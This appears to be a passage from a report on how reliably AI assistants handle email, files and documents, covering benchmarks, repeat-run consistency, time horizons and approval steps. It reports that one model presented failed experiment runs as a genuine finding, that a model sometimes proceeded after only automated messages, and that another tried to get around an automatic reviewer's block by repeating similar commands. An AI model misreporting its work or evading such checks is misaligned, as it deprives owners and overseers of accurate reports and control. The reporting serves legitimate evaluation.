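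Developers have since worked on this weakness. In September, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes when its context fills up and search the earlier material, including requirements that the notes left out. This should make a repeat less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the model still has to search for an instruction that is no longer in its context.

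One incident can't show how often assistants do this kind of thing. OpenAI has an internal test of computer tasks that it selected to provoke misbehavior, so the rates on everyday mail should be lower. GPT-6 Astra produced a misaligned outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With an automatic reviewer checking actions, the rates fell to 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol. The drop from one model to the next is encouraging, but an owner who delegates inbox work every day would still want a mailbox that can recover from a mistake.

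### Files

To reorganize a folder, an assistant needs to know less about people and more about what depends on each file. A spreadsheet that draws figures from another workbook finds it by name and location, so renaming that workbook can break the spreadsheet. Renaming files in a shared folder can also confuse colleagues who didn't ask for the change. And if a folder holds both "Accounts final" and "Accounts final (2)", the accountant may have accepted the older file.

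File work is the easiest of the three to check. A program can compute a checksum for each file, a short code derived from its contents that in practice differs whenever the contents differ. If the assistant was only supposed to move and rename files, the list of checksums should be the same before and after. Comparing the lists takes seconds, and nobody has to open a file. This doesn't show whether each file ended up in the right folder, but the owner can usually find a misplaced file by searching.

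Moves and renames are also easy to reverse, as long as the assistant keeps a list of old and new names. Deleting is riskier, and the risk depends on the method. A file deleted through the desktop normally goes to the Recycle Bin on Windows or the Trash on a Mac, but the usual command-line tools for deleting files bypass both. An assistant that uses commands may therefore work without the protection people expect.

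Overwriting is worse still, because the old contents don't go to the trash by either route. Suppose an assistant tries to move forty invoices into a folder called "Invoices", but the command to create the folder failed. On a Mac, the standard command for moving a file then treats "Invoices" as a new file name. It renames the first invoice "Invoices", replaces it with the second, and so on until only the fortieth is left, all without an error message. An assistant that moves the files one at a time could report that all forty moves succeeded unless it counted the files afterward.

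Three kinds of protection cover different mistakes. The trash keeps deleted files for a while but doesn't help with overwritten ones. Version history, which OneDrive and Google Drive provide for the files they store, keeps earlier contents, so the owner can restore a spreadsheet to how it was before the assistant edited it. A snapshot records a whole folder or disk at one moment. Restoring it can undo almost any mistake, but also loses the work done since. Apple's Time Machine makes hourly backups and Windows offers File History, but both are off until someone turns them on.

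A file synchronization service copies a deletion to every connected device, often within seconds, so a synchronized folder is not a backup. The trash and version history that the service keeps on its own servers protect against such deletions.

Assistants that work on cloud storage, such as Gemini Spark and Copilot Cowork, have an advantage unrelated to their models, because a trash and a version history are normally available there. Files on a local disk have only the protection the owner has set up, which on many home computers is nothing beyond the Recycle Bin. The same wrong deletion may therefore take a minute to undo on one machine and destroy a year of records on another.

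Backing up the files first is usually easy. Forty PDF invoices take up a few megabytes, and the assistant or its owner can copy the folder before work starts. The copy should be somewhere the assistant can't write, since an assistant clearing out duplicates may well treat a backup as a duplicate.

### Documents

Errors in documents are easy to undo but hard to spot. Word can mark every change for the owner to accept or reject, and Google Docs keeps earlier versions automatically, but these features help only if somebody notices that a sentence is wrong.

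To write a good document, an assistant needs to know who will read it, what they will use it for and what they already know. A program can recompute totals, test links and confirm that every figure in the summary also appears in the spreadsheet, but it can't easily check whether the summary misleads. For example, the one-page summary for the accountant might correctly state that software costs fell by a third, when they fell only because an annual license came due in a different quarter. A reader who doesn't know about the license would have no reason to question the statement.

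#### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In the Epoch Automation Reports, which appeared in October, Epoch AI judged whether it would accept AI models' work from an employee. This is closer to the decision a reviewer makes than choosing the better of two pieces of work, as most document tests require. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the set-up in *The Epoch Brief*. Six leading models each received 11 tasks drawn from work at Epoch, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

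*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over. If a human had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions every time.

Two of the failures show that some errors are much easier for a reviewer to spot than others. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic in that style. The model produced a chart so crammed with information that it was hard to read, and anybody who opened the file would have noticed. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The result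 looked clear and rather interesting in the finished write-up, and a reader would have to check the individual runs or question the settings to discover that it was false.

The 65% does not measure how close Epoch is to automating its work. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. The models were better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

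There are also reasons to think the result is too harsh as a guide to ordinary office work. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Leaving out a task that a model can do lowers its average. Epoch also publishes research, so its standards are probably higher than those for a quarterly note to an accountant. Managers revise people's work too, so a draft that needs ten minutes of repair could still count in the forecast's favor, depending on what the checking and repair cost.

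Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave the same test to six newer models in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard. Those two had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but their work was still not acceptable as delivered.

#### Accurate work that misses the point

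Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship and writes about AI, found a similar weakness in one of his own projects. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes how he asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model researched the course, wrote and designed a website, and used critic agents to review every word and other agents to compare the claims with the sources. Mollick checked the result himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors.

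Mollick had asked for something fun, but the model's first version was a dull fifteen-week course with tests. Its next attempt was a childish game. The model also wrote confident explanations of the poems' rhythm and word choice without considering what Auden had said about them. It didn't notice any of these problems itself, but it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick explained it.

This is one user's experience with one project, and Mollick wonders whether he failed to specify what he wanted. Still, it fits well with Epoch's results. Automatic checking seems to work for factual claims, which can be compared against a source, but much less well for judging whether a document suits its reader. If that continues, the owner's review will shift from correcting facts to judging emphasis and tone, which a reviewer can't do by spot-checking a few numbers.

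#### GDPval and other comparisons with professionals

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, gives a much more favorable picture. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*). Each task requires a piece of professional work, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Experts in the occupation compare the model's version with an experienced professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of comparisons.

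That model was much weaker than the ones Epoch tested ten months later, so the two results look inconsistent. The standards explain a good part of the difference. GDPval compares the model's work with another version, so if both have flaws, the model can win with work that an employer would send back. Its tasks also come with a written brief and the necessary reference files, whereas Epoch's models had to find much of the context themselves. A GDPval score is therefore best read as an estimate of drafting quality once somebody has gathered the material. In our invoice task, the search, the downloads and the spreadsheet all come before that point.

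OpenAI did not include GDPval among the results it published for GPT-6 Astra in September, so the newest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, which uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public. The models can browse the web and run commands. Blind comparisons between pairs of their outputs determine their Elo ratings, a system also used to rank chess players. On version 2.1, Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856.

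Under the usual Elo formula, a model whose rating is *d* points higher should win this share of comparisons:

*1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

A nine-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51.3% in head-to-head comparisons, so the top three models are practically level. The ratings rank models against one another and don't show how many of the documents a client or manager would accept.

The Remote Labor Index, the freelance test from the previous section, does measure acceptance. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each deliverable with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, and Anthropic then measured 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

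For the 15.8% result, the testers gave each project up to 24 hours of computing time. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. Even so, The Decoder judged that none of the three Fable 5 examples on display would pass as finished work. The Index probably understates how well assistants handle ordinary documents, because its projects include architecture, animation and audio, which are very different from letters and spreadsheets. The rapid rise in scores is more useful for a three-year forecast than their level.

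A newer test, GDPx, is further from ordinary office work. It has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first in late November. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval because its fields were chosen by their share of the economy. They leave out industries such as government and real estate because they expect the most advanced models to matter less there. That is sensible for tracking the best models, but GDPval's broader mix is a better guide for forecasting how a general assistant will perform on an ordinary computer.

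### Checking, reversibility and quality side by side

The quality figures in the table come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the three kinds of work. The email and file figures come from tests that mix those tasks with other work.

| Kind of work | Ease of checking | Reversibility | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Easy for addresses and attachments; hard for missed messages, tone and relationships | Good for sorting and drafts; limited in time for deleted mail; none that is reliable for sent mail | Best score of 53.9% on business workflows (AutomationBench) |
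| Files | Easy: counts and checksums show whether anything is missing or altered | Good for moves and renames; for deletion and overwriting, depends on trash, version history and snapshots | 50% to 72% of short desktop tasks by command line, depending on the agent and the audit (May 2026) |
| Documents | Easy for totals and links; hard for emphasis, omissions and false conclusions | Very good until somebody sends or relies on the document | 65% of requirements met on average, with no task acceptable as delivered (Epoch AI, October 2026) |

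## Why one success does not guarantee the next

Most of the scores so far are averages over many tasks, with one attempt at each. An owner who delegates the same job every quarter also needs to know how likely the assistant is to succeed again after succeeding once. Two assistants with the same average score can differ widely on this.

### How small errors add up

The simplest way to model a long task is to assume that every step has the same chance *s* of being right, that the steps don't affect one another, and that one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing a task with *n* steps is then *sⁿ*. The table uses 30 and 318 steps, about the averages for Claude Opus 4.7 on the original OSWorld and on OSWorld 2.0.

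| Success rate per step | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

An assistant that makes one mistake in a hundred steps therefore looks good on short tasks and hopeless on long ones.

The formula fits average scores well. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. If it took about as many steps as Opus 4.7, its success rate per step was 99.5%, which implies a score of 86% on 30-step tasks, compared with its actual score of 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Some of this agreement is probably luck, since the leading models also failed about four in five of the shortest tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

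The formula's main weakness is that it ignores repairs. An assistant that opens the wrong folder can usually notice and go back. If 1% of steps go wrong but the assistant repairs half of these errors, its chance of completing 318 steps rises from 4% to 20%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the chance is 73%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors. But an assistant can only repair an error that it notices and can undo. It may not notice that it has misread an invoice amount, because this produces no error message, and it cannot take back an email it has sent.

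*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) compared failed attempts by an early GPT-4 model with those of a later model. The later model was much better at adapting after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the action that had failed. Models still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to find relevant information themselves. An assistant working in a mailbox often faces both problems.

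Long tasks can also make individual steps harder. Zhao (2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, 100 chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. The model attempted each chain eight times in a 24-step version and eight times in a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. It got all 24 of those steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but in 573 of 800 at the long one. Most of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the request, although they added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads).

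When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value for step 24, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. The owner of the invoices could similarly check the spreadsheet before requesting the summary as a separate task. A second open model also did worse on longer chains, but both models are small and the exercise is artificial, so the effect on a commercial assistant could be much smaller.

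### Two assistants with the same average

Researchers use two measures to describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an assistant completes a task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

*pass^k = pᵏ*

A benchmark reports the average of these values over all its tasks. Because testers don't know *p*, they run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and estimate

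*pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*

*pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. For example, ten runs contain 120 possible groups of three. If seven of the ten runs succeeded, 35 of those groups consist entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%.

Two assistants can both average 70% in different ways. A steady one always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest, while an erratic one has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

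| Assistant | Average score | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Erratic | 70% | over 99.99% | 3% |

Ten runs of a quarterly invoice job take two and a half years. With the steady assistant, the owner learns in the first quarter whether it can do the job, and that result holds until the job changes. The erratic one has about a 3% chance of completing all ten runs without a failure, and its success in the first quarter does not help the owner predict whether it will succeed in the second.

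Retries help the erratic assistant but not the steady one. If a program can reliably check whether an attempt succeeded, allowing up to three attempts raises the erratic assistant's success rate to 97%. So a high pass@k is useful only if somebody can pick out the good attempt and the assistant can safely repeat the work, as it can when totaling invoices but not when emailing an accountant.

Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

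### Why the same request gives different results

Agents are also inconsistent on office tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, April 2026) reports ten runs of Agent S3, an agent using GPT-5, on OSWorld's short desktop tasks. The agent completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so about 42% succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A user who saw one of those tasks succeed once would have good reason to trust the agent with it, but the agent would fail at it sooner or later.

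Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then tested three possible causes: randomness, unclear instructions and changes of plan. They compared settings by pass^3.

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Switching this randomness off had mixed results for three small open models. The share of tasks completed in all three attempts (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL. Making each run follow the same written plan didn't consistently help either. A model that always responds to a screen in the same way may still meet a slightly different screen, and it then has less freedom to adapt.

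The next table shows pass^3 for three stronger systems.

| Setting | GPT-5 (Agent S3) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
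| Clearer instructions and a plan refined twice from earlier runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Changes that did not affect the task still reduced Claude's pass^3 by more than five points. The smaller drop for GPT-5 could be due to chance.

Clearer instructions helped all three systems. The researchers rewrote each request to state what the automatic checker would check, without explaining how to do the task. For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with the clearer request was as reliable as up to five retries with the original. Some of the assistant's apparent unreliability therefore comes from ambiguous requests. In the invoice task, the assistant may read "this quarter" as the calendar quarter in one run and the tax quarter in the next. The owner can fix this by writing the dates into the request and reusing it.

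Feedback on what had gone wrong helped most, especially for Kimi. But the simulated user who gave the feedback could see the checker's results. A real owner would first have to notice that the attempt had failed.

Plans based on earlier runs helped GPT-5 a good deal and Kimi a little, but Claude did slightly worse with them than with clear instructions alone. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this was due to Claude's tendency to write code. Code changes files without showing anything on the screen, so the system that reviewed the earlier runs missed much of what Claude had done. The method also relied on knowing which earlier runs had succeeded.

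The assistants of late 2026 are much stronger than these systems, but a higher average score doesn't show how consistent an assistant is. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified in a single run. If it always passes or always fails any given task, its pass^10, the share of tasks it would complete in all ten of ten attempts, is also 86%. If it has an 86% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its pass^10 is 0.86¹⁰, or 22%. A buyer who sees only the single-run score can't tell where in that range the assistant falls.

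### Reliability across two years of models

An owner also needs an assistant that handles a reworded request, flags when it is likely to be wrong, and does little damage when it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues took these requirements from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve metrics in four groups. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

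The tests used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. They also used airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, but only the 26 that earlier work had verified as free of errors. Each model attempted each task five times. It also faced five rewordings of the request, deliberate faults such as failed connections, and changes to the data format.

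| Dimension | What it covers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar steps and similar cost on repeated runs | Outcomes vary between runs for all models, with no steady improvement |
| Robustness | Performance despite faults, changed formats and reworded requests | Most models cope with faults and format changes; many still stumble on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the model's stated confidence matches its results | Confidence levels have become more accurate, but telling successes from failures has improved on only one benchmark |
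| Safety | How often the model breaks rules, and how much harm that does | Recent models break far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

The overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, rose only slightly over 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

The measure of outcome consistency for one task is *(2p − 1)²*, where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. It is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. The steady assistant above would score 1 and the erratic one 0.16. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to do a task.

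The results on confidence matter most to an owner deciding what to check. Calibration means the model's stated confidence matches its success rate, so a calibrated model succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination means the model is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. To measure it, the researchers paired every success with every failure and counted how often the success had the higher confidence.

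A model can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. If the erratic assistant reports 70% confidence after every task, that matches its average success rate, but the owner still doesn't know which three jobs in ten to redo. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. GAIA's open-ended tasks are closer to general office work, so the mixed result isn't very reassuring.

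Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one software harness for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Their choice of metrics and the equal weights in the overall score are partly a matter of taste. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make the models look more consistent than they are in normal use. Other researchers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so the corrected version is the right source for the consistency results.

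Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate measures of reliability become unnecessary only near perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. A model that averages 98% accuracy must score at least 0.92 on outcome consistency, so steady and erratic assistants differ little on easy tasks. At 50%, a model could score anything from 0 to 1. The best assistants probably complete between half and two thirds of long office tasks, so consistency still needs to be measured separately for those tasks.

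Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, such as when someone wants a variety of ideas. The researchers agree and suggest leaving out metrics that don't suit a particular use. There seems to be little reason to want variety when handling invoices, though.

### Converting a time horizon to a higher success rate

Many forecasts of AI ability use a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve of success rate against human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually finishes them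 several times faster than a person.

A 50% success rate is far too low for sending invoices to an accountant. To estimate horizons at higher rates, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that a model has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If *T(p)* is the horizon at success rate *p*, then

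*T(p) = T(q) × ln p / ln q*

A model's 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of its 50% horizon (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 = 0.0145). A model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks could succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 1 minute 44 seconds or less.

Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, implies that the 80% horizon is 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR found that it was four to six times shorter. For GPT-5, the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which is 5.5 times shorter. The formula predicts 44 minutes at 80%. Models therefore fail on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies, and the true 99% horizon is probably even shorter than one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon.

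Ord has since changed his mind. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that uses the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how things fail:

*S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)*

Here *S(t)* is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, λ sets the time scale, and *k* describes how the failure rate changes as the task continues. (This *k* is not the number of attempts in pass^k.) A *k* of 1 gives Ord's original formula, and a *k* below 1 means the failure rate falls. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people.

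The table compares three curves for a model with a 50% horizon of two hours. METR uses the log-logistic curve. The log-logistic and Weibull calculations assume that the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, a ratio in the middle of METR's range.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
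| 90% | 18 minutes | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 1 minute 44 seconds | 35 seconds | 18 seconds |

The two curves that match METR's gap give nearly the same horizon at 90%, but at 99% one horizon is twice as long as the other. In Hamilton's own fits the difference is twentyfold, and the data don't show which curve is right. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". The figures in the bottom row are better read as a warning about the method than as estimates of what an assistant can do.

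METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant succeeds at least 99% of the time on one kind of job, a tester would need to see 299 successes in a row. An owner who has seen the job succeed four quarters in a row can only rule out a success rate below 47% with the same confidence.

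The 50% horizons are uncertain too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modeling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It also reported that the results were growing more sensitive to modeling choices as models solved more of its tasks. METR now considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

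#### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

Hamilton's result seems to show that an assistant becomes less likely to fail as it works, perhaps because it has understood the task by then, but Zhao shows that the same curve could arise without any such improvement. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, high for some tasks and low for others. As tasks get longer, the assistant fails nearly all of the difficult ones, so most of its remaining successes are on easy ones. The success curve, averaged over both kinds, then flattens just as it would if the failure rate fell during each task.

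Repeated runs suggest that tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which every run succeeded or every run failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Another analysis Zhao cites found that requiring four successes out of four shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. If every task had the same constant failure rate, the horizon would shorten by a factor of four. A success is therefore evidence that the assistant will succeed at the same task again, but much weaker evidence that it will succeed at a different task of the same length.

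The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and those that take 30. Much ordinary office work falls in that range, so a short job may not be much safer to delegate than one several times as long.

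The constant-failure formula is even less accurate for office tasks than for software tasks. Opus 4.7 completed 20% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a skilled person less than 45 minutes. If those tasks typically take half an hour, the formula predicts a success rate of about 0.3% on tasks of nearly two hours, but Opus 4.7 completed 16.7% of the tasks that take between 90 and 137 minutes. An owner would learn more about an assistant's reliability at the invoice job by running it ten times on a copy of last quarter's mailbox, with sending switched off, than by estimating a success rate from any published time horizon.

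## Deciding which actions must wait for approval

An assistant that succeeded last quarter may fail this quarter, so its user needs it to stop before a mistake can do harm. An approval step makes the assistant wait until the user agrees. Deciding where to put these steps is hard because asking before every action would mean hundreds of questions on a long task, while never asking would let the assistant send whatever it had produced.

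### Rules, judgment and a second model

**Fixed rules** require approval for certain types of action. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report published with an agent that worked in a web browser, describes an early set. OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how reversible it would be. Operator was supposed to ask before buying something, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and to refuse some tasks outright, such as trading stocks.

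Fixed rules are easiest to enforce on connectors. Sending an email through a connector is a separate, named request, so the harness can hold it until the owner clicks "approve". With screen control, the harness receives only the position of a click, so it can't easily distinguish "Send" from "Save draft". Rules are also harder to enforce on programs that the assistant writes, which could delete files while doing something else.

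**The model's own judgment** can cover these cases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company puts a confirmation policy in the model's standing instructions, and developers building on the model can add their own. The model then decides whether the policy covers its next action. It can also ask the owner about things no rule lists, such as which quarter they mean.

A model that decides when to ask for approval may not ask about its own mistakes. If it misreads an amount and has high confidence in the total, it has no reason to stop. Training a model to finish more tasks doesn't solve this. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that such training made a small open model more capable but didn't reliably teach it to avoid hazards such as fake websites. Once its training also included examples of working around hazards and of refusing, the model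 avoided harm in 66.3% of cases on a safety test. Further training on finishing tasks lowered that slightly, to 64.3%.

Asking also helps only if the model waits for a real answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the model very difficult simulated hacking tasks. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after only automated messages. A connector that stays locked until the owner clicks to approve avoids this problem.

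**A second model** can check the actions that the first one proposes. OpenAI's Codex does this with a feature called Auto-review. The assistant works freely inside a sandbox, and Auto-review examines certain commands that would run outside it. If it judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the assistant not to try anything similar. In a test that began just after such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra did not try in any run.

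The next table shows where each method would probably stop the invoice task. It assumes fixed rules that cover overwriting, deleting, sharing and sending.

| Point in the task | Fixed rules | Model's judgment | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This quarter" could mean two periods | No stop | Stops if the model notices | No stop |
| A download would overwrite an older invoice | Stops | Should stop | Blocks it, unless the owner allowed it |
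| The spreadsheet total is wrong | No stop | Stops only if the model doubts the figure | No stop, because entering a number is harmless |
| The summary is ready for the accountant | Stops | May stop, or may treat "send it" in the request as permission | Lets it through, because the owner asked for it |
| The address belongs to somebody else with a similar name | Stops, as for any email | Stops only if the model notices | Blocks it if it can look up the right address |

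A second model that checks whether the owner authorized an action may let the whole task run without human review. That could be a good safeguard, but it doesn't satisfy a forecast that requires a person to review the action. None of the methods reliably pauses the task when the total is wrong, and the owner's only good chance to catch the error is just before the email is sent.

### When asking is worth the interruption

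Whether to ask depends on four quantities. Let *q* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *c* the cost of interrupting the reviewer. If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is *qL*. If it asks, the owner pays *c* every time and still suffers the mistakes that the review misses, so the expected cost is *c + q(1 − d)L*. Asking is cheaper when

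*c + q(1 − d)L < qL*, which simplifies to *q × d × L > c*.

The figures below are invented, and value the owner's time at $60 an hour.

| | Sending the summary | Renaming a file |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the action is wrong (*q*) | 10% | 2% |
| Chance the owner catches it (*d*) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss if it goes ahead (*L*) | $200, for correcting the accounts and apologizing | $1, for a minute spent undoing it |
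| Cost of interrupting (*c*) | $2, for two minutes of reading | $0.25, for 15 seconds |
| *q × d × L* | $10 | $0.01 |
| Decision | Ask | Don't ask |

If the other figures stay the same, asking for approval of the email is worthwhile as long as at least one summary in fifty is wrong. Asking about the file would be worthwhile only if more than half of the new names were wrong.

Whether the assistant should ask can depend heavily on *d*. Suppose that renaming the file would break a link in another workbook and cause $100 of trouble. If *d* is still 50%, *q × d × L* rises to $1, so the assistant should ask. But the owner has probably forgotten about the link and would approve the new name. If *d* is only 5%, the product is 10 cents, and the question isn't worth asking. A program that searches for links before renaming anything would be far more useful than asking the owner.

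The same applies to the email. If the approval box shows only the recipient and the words "Send this message?", the owner has almost no chance of catching a wrong total. Listing the invoices and their amounts makes the error easier to catch, which raises *d*, but also gives the owner more to read, which raises *c*. The rule also assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct action and that earlier prompts don't affect later answers, but in practice people tire of prompts.

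#### Horvitz's analysis of when to act, ask or do nothing

The rule is a special case of one that Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, published in 1999. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that read messages in Outlook and offered to add meetings to the calendar. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted this help. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

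Each option has one value if the user wants the appointment and another if the user doesn't. Its expected value is the average of the two, weighted by *p*. With some illustrative values:

| Option | Value if wanted | Value if not wanted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.4*p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.2*p* |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 | *p* |

Let *p* be the chance that an action is right, and *q = 1 − p* the chance that it is wrong. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below 17%, asking for approval is best between 17% and 75%, and acting without asking is best above 75%. Acting loses *L* if the action is wrong. Asking always loses *c*, plus *L* if the action is wrong and the reviewer misses the mistake. If *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches a mistake, the boundary between asking and acting, here 75%, is where *q × d × L = c*.

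LookOut's users knew whether they wanted a meeting, so their answers settled the question, but the owner of the invoices may approve a wrong total believing it is correct.

Horvitz also pointed out that how sure a program should be before it acts depends on the situation. It should be surer when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm. Users could set LookOut's two thresholds themselves, much as they now adjust approval settings. Another principle was that an uncertain program should do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the likely week and left the rest to the user. An assistant that saves an email as a draft instead of sending it follows the same principle.

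### What each approval design misses

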